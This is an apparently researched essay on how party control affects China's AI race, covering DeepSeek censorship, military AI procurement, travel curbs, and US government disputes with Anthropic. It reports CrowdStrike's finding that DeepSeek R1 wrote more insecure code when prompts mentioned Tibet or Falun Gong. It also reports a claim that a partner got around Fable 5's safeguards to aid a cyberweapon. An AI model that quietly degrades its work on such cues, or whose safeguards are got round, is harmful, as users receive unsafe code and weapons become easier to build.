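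Censorship would slow China down in the AI competition mainly if it also made models worse at unrelated tasks. A model censored on the Tiananmen Square massacre may still be excellent at writing software.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, compared the model's reasoning with its final answers across many subjects. It found the most censorship on questions about legal institutions, politics and historical events, and none on questions about technology and science, even though Chinese social media sites suppress some news in those fields.

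To check whether the models understood the requests they refused, Liu and colleagues also asked the four Chinese models to classify each request by whether it involved organising other people. Three complied, and they correctly classified 95% of the purely critical requests as involving no organising. These models had learned to withhold help with such requests even though they could distinguish criticism from organising.

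The best evidence of harm outside politics is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 50 programming tasks, with and without irrelevant details about the customer. Without these details, 19% of R1's replies contained security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western open-weight model, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

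The Tibet result is less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike sent each of the 50 tasks five times, which gives 250 replies for each version of the prompt:

- Flawed replies without the added details: 250 × 0.19 ≈ 48
- Flawed replies with the Tibetan control system: 250 × 0.272 = 68

If the replies were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tried 120 altered versions of the prompt, so a few such differences would probably have appeared even if politics had no effect. An AI model judged the code and agreed with a human about 91% of the time. But CrowdStrike found worse code for Falun Gong and Uyghurs as well as Tibet, and chance is a poor explanation for that pattern.

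CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party's values may have led the model to associate the groups' names with something bad, which then made its code worse. Few customers mention Tibet or Falun Gong when they ask for code, and R1's code was nearly as secure as the Western model's when prompts did not mention them.

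An experiment that removed censorship from DeepSeek's R1 also found no general damage from it. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer questions on forbidden subjects and named the new version *R1 1776*. If the censorship had been suppressing R1's other abilities, removing it should have improved them, but Perplexity reports that R1 1776 performed on a par with the original in mathematics and reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* shows results from four tests, including two in mathematics. Perplexity was describing its own product, and retraining cannot restore text that DeepSeek left out of its training data. Still, leaving out political essays removes little that would help a model write programs.

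China's internet censorship affects American models too. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov's *"Multi-part case study on China's media"* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus among these models.

Censorship may even have helped Chinese developers. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before its own companies had anything as good, which gave them time to catch up without losing their home market. The benefit is hard to measure because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China anyway.

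### The crackdown on technology companies

Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government disciplined its largest technology companies. Regulators halted Ant Group's listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed its shares in New York. State bodies took seats on some companies' boards. The government also destroyed most of the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

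The Carnegie Endowment attributes the crackdown partly to party officials' confidence. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and many officials thought China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. They expected strict control to do little harm and thought it might even direct innovation towards more valuable uses.

The Carnegie Endowment's history does not estimate how much the crackdown reduced investment or the number of start-ups. In a widely quoted 2024 report, the Financial Times used data from the research company IT Juzi to show that the number of new Chinese start-ups had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The real fall was probably much smaller, because such databases often add a company only when it raises money, which may be years after its founding. The figures also cover all industries, and the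 same period included the Covid lockdowns and a property crisis.

In 2017 Chinese companies received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, and American companies received 38%. By 2025 private investors were putting 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones. Much of this change came from the American boom after ChatGPT, and Washington has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, long after the crackdown had ended. Investors may still have feared another crackdown, but a weak economy and the American restrictions could also explain the fall.

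To isolate the effect of the crackdown, a study would have to compare companies that regulators targeted with similar ones they left alone. Without that comparison, attributing the measured drop in investment to the crackdown is a matter of judgement.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind in language models. Google and every European company also lacked a comparable product at the time, so the crackdown may not have been the cause.

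The Chinese government then changed course. Economic growth fell to about 3% in 2022, protests broke out against the lockdowns, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Officials gave the country's main economic planning agency a larger role in AI policy and put off a general AI law. The Carnegie Endowment points out that they also had less need to be strict with chatbots than with social media, because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user at a time and cannot go viral.

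The crackdown did not stop a new generation of companies from forming. MiniMax started in 2021, during the crackdown, and Moonshot and DeepSeek followed in 2023. All three could raise money or draw on a wealthy parent company. Founders who gave up their plans in those years left no comparable record, so the success of these three does not prove that the crackdown did little harm.

The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in Chinese policy: leaders loosen control when they think China is behind in technology and tighten it when they think China is strong. DeepSeek's success in 2025 made them more confident, which usually leads to tighter control, but the economy was still weak, which usually leads to looser control. Policy has turned only a few times since 2017, which is little basis for a prediction, but the restrictions on AI researchers since DeepSeek's success fit the pattern.

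### Travel limits for researchers

After R1's release, some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they knew things the government might classify as state secrets. Officials in Zhejiang, its home province, also reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal.

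In 2026 China's advice on foreign travel became a requirement for some AI specialists. Government agencies began requiring leading specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May. China has long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but applying them to employees of private companies is unusual. Officials choose people by their importance to the country rather than by rank.

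By September officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither gives the number of people affected.

China's new border rules took effect on September 15. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), officials can stop citizens who engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security from leaving. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) says the rules cover anyone officials consider a potential threat to the country's technology security. If that broader description is right, a researcher could lose the right to travel without breaking any law.

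Travel limits may help China in the short run by keeping researchers and their knowledge in the country. In the longer run they would hurt, because researchers who cannot attend foreign conferences hear about new methods later, and companies find it harder to recruit people who expect to lose their freedom to travel. Bloomberg's reports suggest that ambitious engineers may leave China earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. This is plausible, but neither report offers evidence that it has happened.

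### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, shows what the founders of a successful Chinese company can lose. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December for $2 billion.

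The Chinese government investigated the sale of Manus to Meta and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In the spring of 2026 it blocked the deal on national security grounds, although Manus was by then based in Singapore and Meta is an American company. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In September Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

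Democracies also block sales of technology companies, and the United States often reviews foreign purchases of American ones. Manus's founders had less protection than founders in a democracy, because Chinese officials could keep them in the country during the investigation and no independent court could overrule the officials. Founders who hope to sell to a foreign buyer now have a reason to start their companies outside China, and investors have a reason to pay less for a company whose founders remain within Beijing's reach. Manus had already left China, and it is not clear that the country got much of it back, though the Chinese government would reply that it kept a valuable company out of American hands.

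A single case cannot show how many founders have changed their plans. A better test would be to compare how many new AI companies with Chinese founders registered in each country before and after April 2026.

### Where researchers go

The available figures suggest that China has gained a larger share of AI researchers despite party control. The think tank MacroPolo, which tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, found that the share of leading AI researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. China made these gains during the crackdown and some of the world's strictest Covid lockdowns. Better pay and more research jobs at home probably outweighed the loss of freedom for many people.

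Chinese researchers who have moved to the United States mostly stay there. A separate Carnegie study followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Some prominent researchers do return, such as Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. China therefore seems to be keeping more of its young researchers without winning back many of the established ones.

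Fewer researchers from anywhere are now moving to the United States. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts the fall in AI researchers and developers moving there at 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year alone. Together these figures imply that the number was still at about 55% of its 2017 level a year earlier:

(1 − 0.89) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.55

About half of the drop since 2017 happened in the last year. Chinese travel limits cannot be the main cause, because the figures cover people from all countries and the strictest limits came later.

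American policy is a more likely cause of the fall. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that it links to military-civil fusion. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and in September it introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has shown how much of the fall these measures caused.

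American visa rules make the harm from Chinese travel limits harder to see, because they keep some people in China whom the party's restrictions might otherwise have driven out. A young researcher in Beijing who might have gone to Stanford or OpenAI now faces obstacles from both governments.

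## Does control over companies give China a military advantage?

The Chinese Communist Party can put more pressure on an AI company to serve the armed forces than the American government can. There is little sign that it needs to, because thousands of Chinese companies and universities already compete for military contracts. The American government also became much more willing to coerce AI companies in 2026, so the two countries differ less in this respect than they did a year ago.

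The argument for a Chinese advantage is that a Chinese developer could hardly refuse to work for the army, while an American company can turn down military work. Google, for example, decided in 2018 not to renew a contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. Control over companies gives China an advantage only if they would otherwise refuse, and if the army can make good use of what they provide.

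### How military-civil fusion works

Chinese leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry for decades. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) starts its history in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defense policy. Military-civil fusion is meant to open civilian technology to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and to make the inefficient state arms makers compete with outsiders. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, but the policy's goals seem not to have changed.

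Several laws support the policy. The National Security Law of 2015 requires organisations and citizens to give necessary support to the police, the security agencies and the relevant military bodies. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian property after ordering a mobilisation, and a 2020 revision of the National Defense Law allows mobilisation when the country's "development interests" are threatened. These laws are much more specific about emergencies than about peacetime, when the military would normally seek a new targeting program by publishing a request and waiting for bids.

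According to McFaul and colleagues, military work can bring companies higher profit margins than civilian sales, as well as subsidies, prestige and access to later contracts that the army does not advertise. Nearly 3,800 organisations bid for the AI contracts in their study, and fewer than half won one. If so many want the work, the army rarely has to force companies to do it.

Military-civil fusion includes buying from commercial technology companies, which does not depend on authoritarian rule. The Pentagon does this too, and Chinese officials under Hu Jintao studied American practice when they designed their reforms.

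### What the Chinese army buys

McFaul and colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown research center, produced the largest public study of Chinese military AI purchases. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They sorted the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts by the ownership each reported. The number of contracts for state-owned companies in the table below is calculated from the study's averages.

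| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Companies without declared state ownership won about 48% of these contracts but only 26% of the money. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutes with long-standing military ties. Newcomers have entered the market, but established arms makers still win the largest contracts.

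iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any newcomer. It has close ties to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems, and one of its contracts was for translating speech. Another newcomer, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon. But Tengden has ties to the state through its founder, a former senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and through investments by two regional governments.

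Civilian universities also win military contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, including work on a "kill web", a network that connects sensors and weapons at sea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* describes the army's requests for bids on tools that recognise people by their walk, recover deleted data, and generate or detect deepfakes. It suggests that the army publishes such detailed requests to reach commercial suppliers.

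These contracts show what the Chinese army bought, but not whether the products work or how they would perform in battle. The sample is also small and incomplete, because classified purchases do not appear and about a quarter of the notices give no price. The study counts virtual-reality training, logistics software and much else as AI. The contracts with a known price totaled $535.5 million over two years, out of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the newcomers' success. China's technology industry grew enormously in the same period, so the army would probably have found more private suppliers anyway.

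### DeepSeek in military tenders

Most of these suppliers are specialists, so the contracts are weak evidence about the companies that build China's frontier models. DeepSeek is the exception, because buyers ask for its models by name. According to Taiwan News, Reuters found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that mentioned them in 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents in six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek, and private companies won most of those contracts. Both numbers are tiny for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

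The state-owned arms maker Norinco has unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour, according to a Reuters investigation carried by TechCentral. Reuters relied on research papers, patents and procurement records, which show more about what the PLA wants than about what it has in service. The investigation also found that the PLA was still using and seeking Nvidia chips.

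None of this required the party to give DeepSeek an order. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so any contractor, or a foreign army, can build a military product on them without asking the company. But a US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, according to The Jerusalem Post. Even if that is true, help given willingly doesn't show that compulsion works.

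Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology think DeepSeek is efficient enough for drones and other equipment with little power or a poor connection. According to Cheung and Lau, other researchers complain of small test samples, unpredictable delays and results that they could not reproduce on a disrupted network. Experts at an artillery academy found that R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, so the experts either tested a smaller version or misunderstood the models. Published military research on DeepSeek is therefore an unreliable guide to what the army can do with it.

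### Obstacles inside the Chinese military

Corruption is the best-documented obstacle. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department, which buys weapons, asked the public to report corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that time. He lost his post as defense minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him in 2024 for taking and giving bribes. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, who had run the department before Li.

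This has affected AI suppliers too. One of the largest DeepSeek contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company from Shanxi province that sells servers with Huawei's chips. The military later banned it from bidding for a year because it had submitted false documents. Removing dishonest officers and suppliers may eventually improve procurement. For now, though, an officer who has watched several superiors disappear may prefer a familiar state-owned supplier to an unknown start-up, because nobody will suspect a bribe.

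Secrecy keeps out many of the companies that military-civil fusion is supposed to attract. A company needs clearance to work on classified projects, and without it engineers cannot see the data or equipment that their software has to work with. McFaul and colleagues find that newcomers still face high barriers, especially for major weapons. The Pentagon has the same problem, so secrecy puts China at a disadvantage only to the extent that its rules are stricter or its clearances harder to get than those in the United States.

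China also has almost no combat records of its own to train or test AI on, because it last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. It can learn from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars, but these are poor ways to find out whether a program will cope with an enemy who is trying to deceive it. American forces, by contrast, used Anthropic's Claude during the 2026 war with Iran, according to a CNBC article summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

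Command is the hardest obstacle to judge. Political officers share authority with commanders throughout the PLA, and the party's leaders have long been reluctant to let junior officers make their own decisions. They may be just as reluctant to trust a machine, particularly one whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Some of the researchers whom Cheung and Lau cite worry that such systems would weaken human oversight and make it unclear who was responsible for a killing. But the PLA's own publications have said for years that some officers cannot assess a situation or make a decision. Leaders who distrust their officers might welcome software that advises them, or that lets headquarters control more of the battle directly. Nobody outside the PLA can tell whether the leaders' distrust of officers outweighs their reluctance to trust machines.

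### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American AI companies have mostly been willing to work for the military. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling that summer. Together the four contracts could be worth $800 million, more than the combined value of all the Chinese contracts with known prices in the CSET study. However, the Pentagon may not spend that much, and the Chinese total leaves out secret purchases.

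The dispute with Anthropic began in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a private company could not dictate how the military used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. In March, after talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The label barred Anthropic from military contracts and stopped other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

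Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the first law is about sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person".

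The government showed the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court did not think Anthropic had hostile intentions, but found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge replied that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

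In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

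The dispute partly supports the argument for a Chinese advantage. Anthropic, an American company, refused two military uses of Claude and has kept refusing, which a Chinese company probably could not have done. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said the military was not using Claude for "war activities". But the Pentagon chose this outcome, since it could have kept Claude for everything else. One company's refusal also does not matter much to a military that can buy a similar model from a competitor. OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

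### The withdrawal order of June 2026

Anthropic lost customers because of the designation but remained free to sell its models to everyone else. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

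In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis. It probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, as it had done to stop chip sales to China. Rozenshtein thinks it is plausible that the department's authority covers a model's weights but doubtful that it covers remote use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

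The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

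Access to Anthropic's AI models returned on July 1, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test its future frontier models before release. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration agreed.

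Only ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the government now has a licensing system in all but name. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* shares this worry and reports Michael saying that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The denial is hard to check because the government has kept its "voluntary" framework for new models secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was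 unclear even which models the framework covers.

### What remains of the contrast

The June order closely resembled Chinese practice. Officials instructed a private company, Anthropic, without publishing their reasons, and the company obeyed the same day. Anthropic then had a strong incentive to reach an agreement, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors would not want a company whose products the government could switch off.

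The clearest remaining difference is what a company can do after a dispute with the government. Anthropic criticised the government in public, won one of its two lawsuits and still has its limits on military use. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report. Chinese regulators had stopped Ant Group's listing within days of a critical speech. No leading Chinese AI developer is known to have publicly refused a military request, which could mean that they are all willing, are afraid to refuse, or refuse privately.

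The argument attributes to China the power to make companies build things for the military, but the American measures did not force Anthropic to do so. The Pentagon stopped buying from the company, and the Commerce Department blocked its sales. The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to that power. It lets the president require companies to put government orders first, though no court has decided whether he could use it to make an AI developer remove its safeguards.

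A government can easily force a company to hand over a finished model or a building full of chips, but it is much harder to force researchers to have good ideas, or to notice when they are holding back. For military AI, engineers have to work with officers for months to adapt a model to particular sensors and weapons, and reluctant engineers can do this badly without openly refusing.

Party control would probably help China most in a long war, when the government could requisition commercial data centers and assign their engineers to the army within days. An American president would have to rely on the Defense Production Act, new legislation or the companies' goodwill, all of which might take longer. But the United States would start with at least seven times as much compute, so the American government would have more than the Chinese government even if it obtained only a fifth of its country's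 compute and the Chinese government took all of China's.
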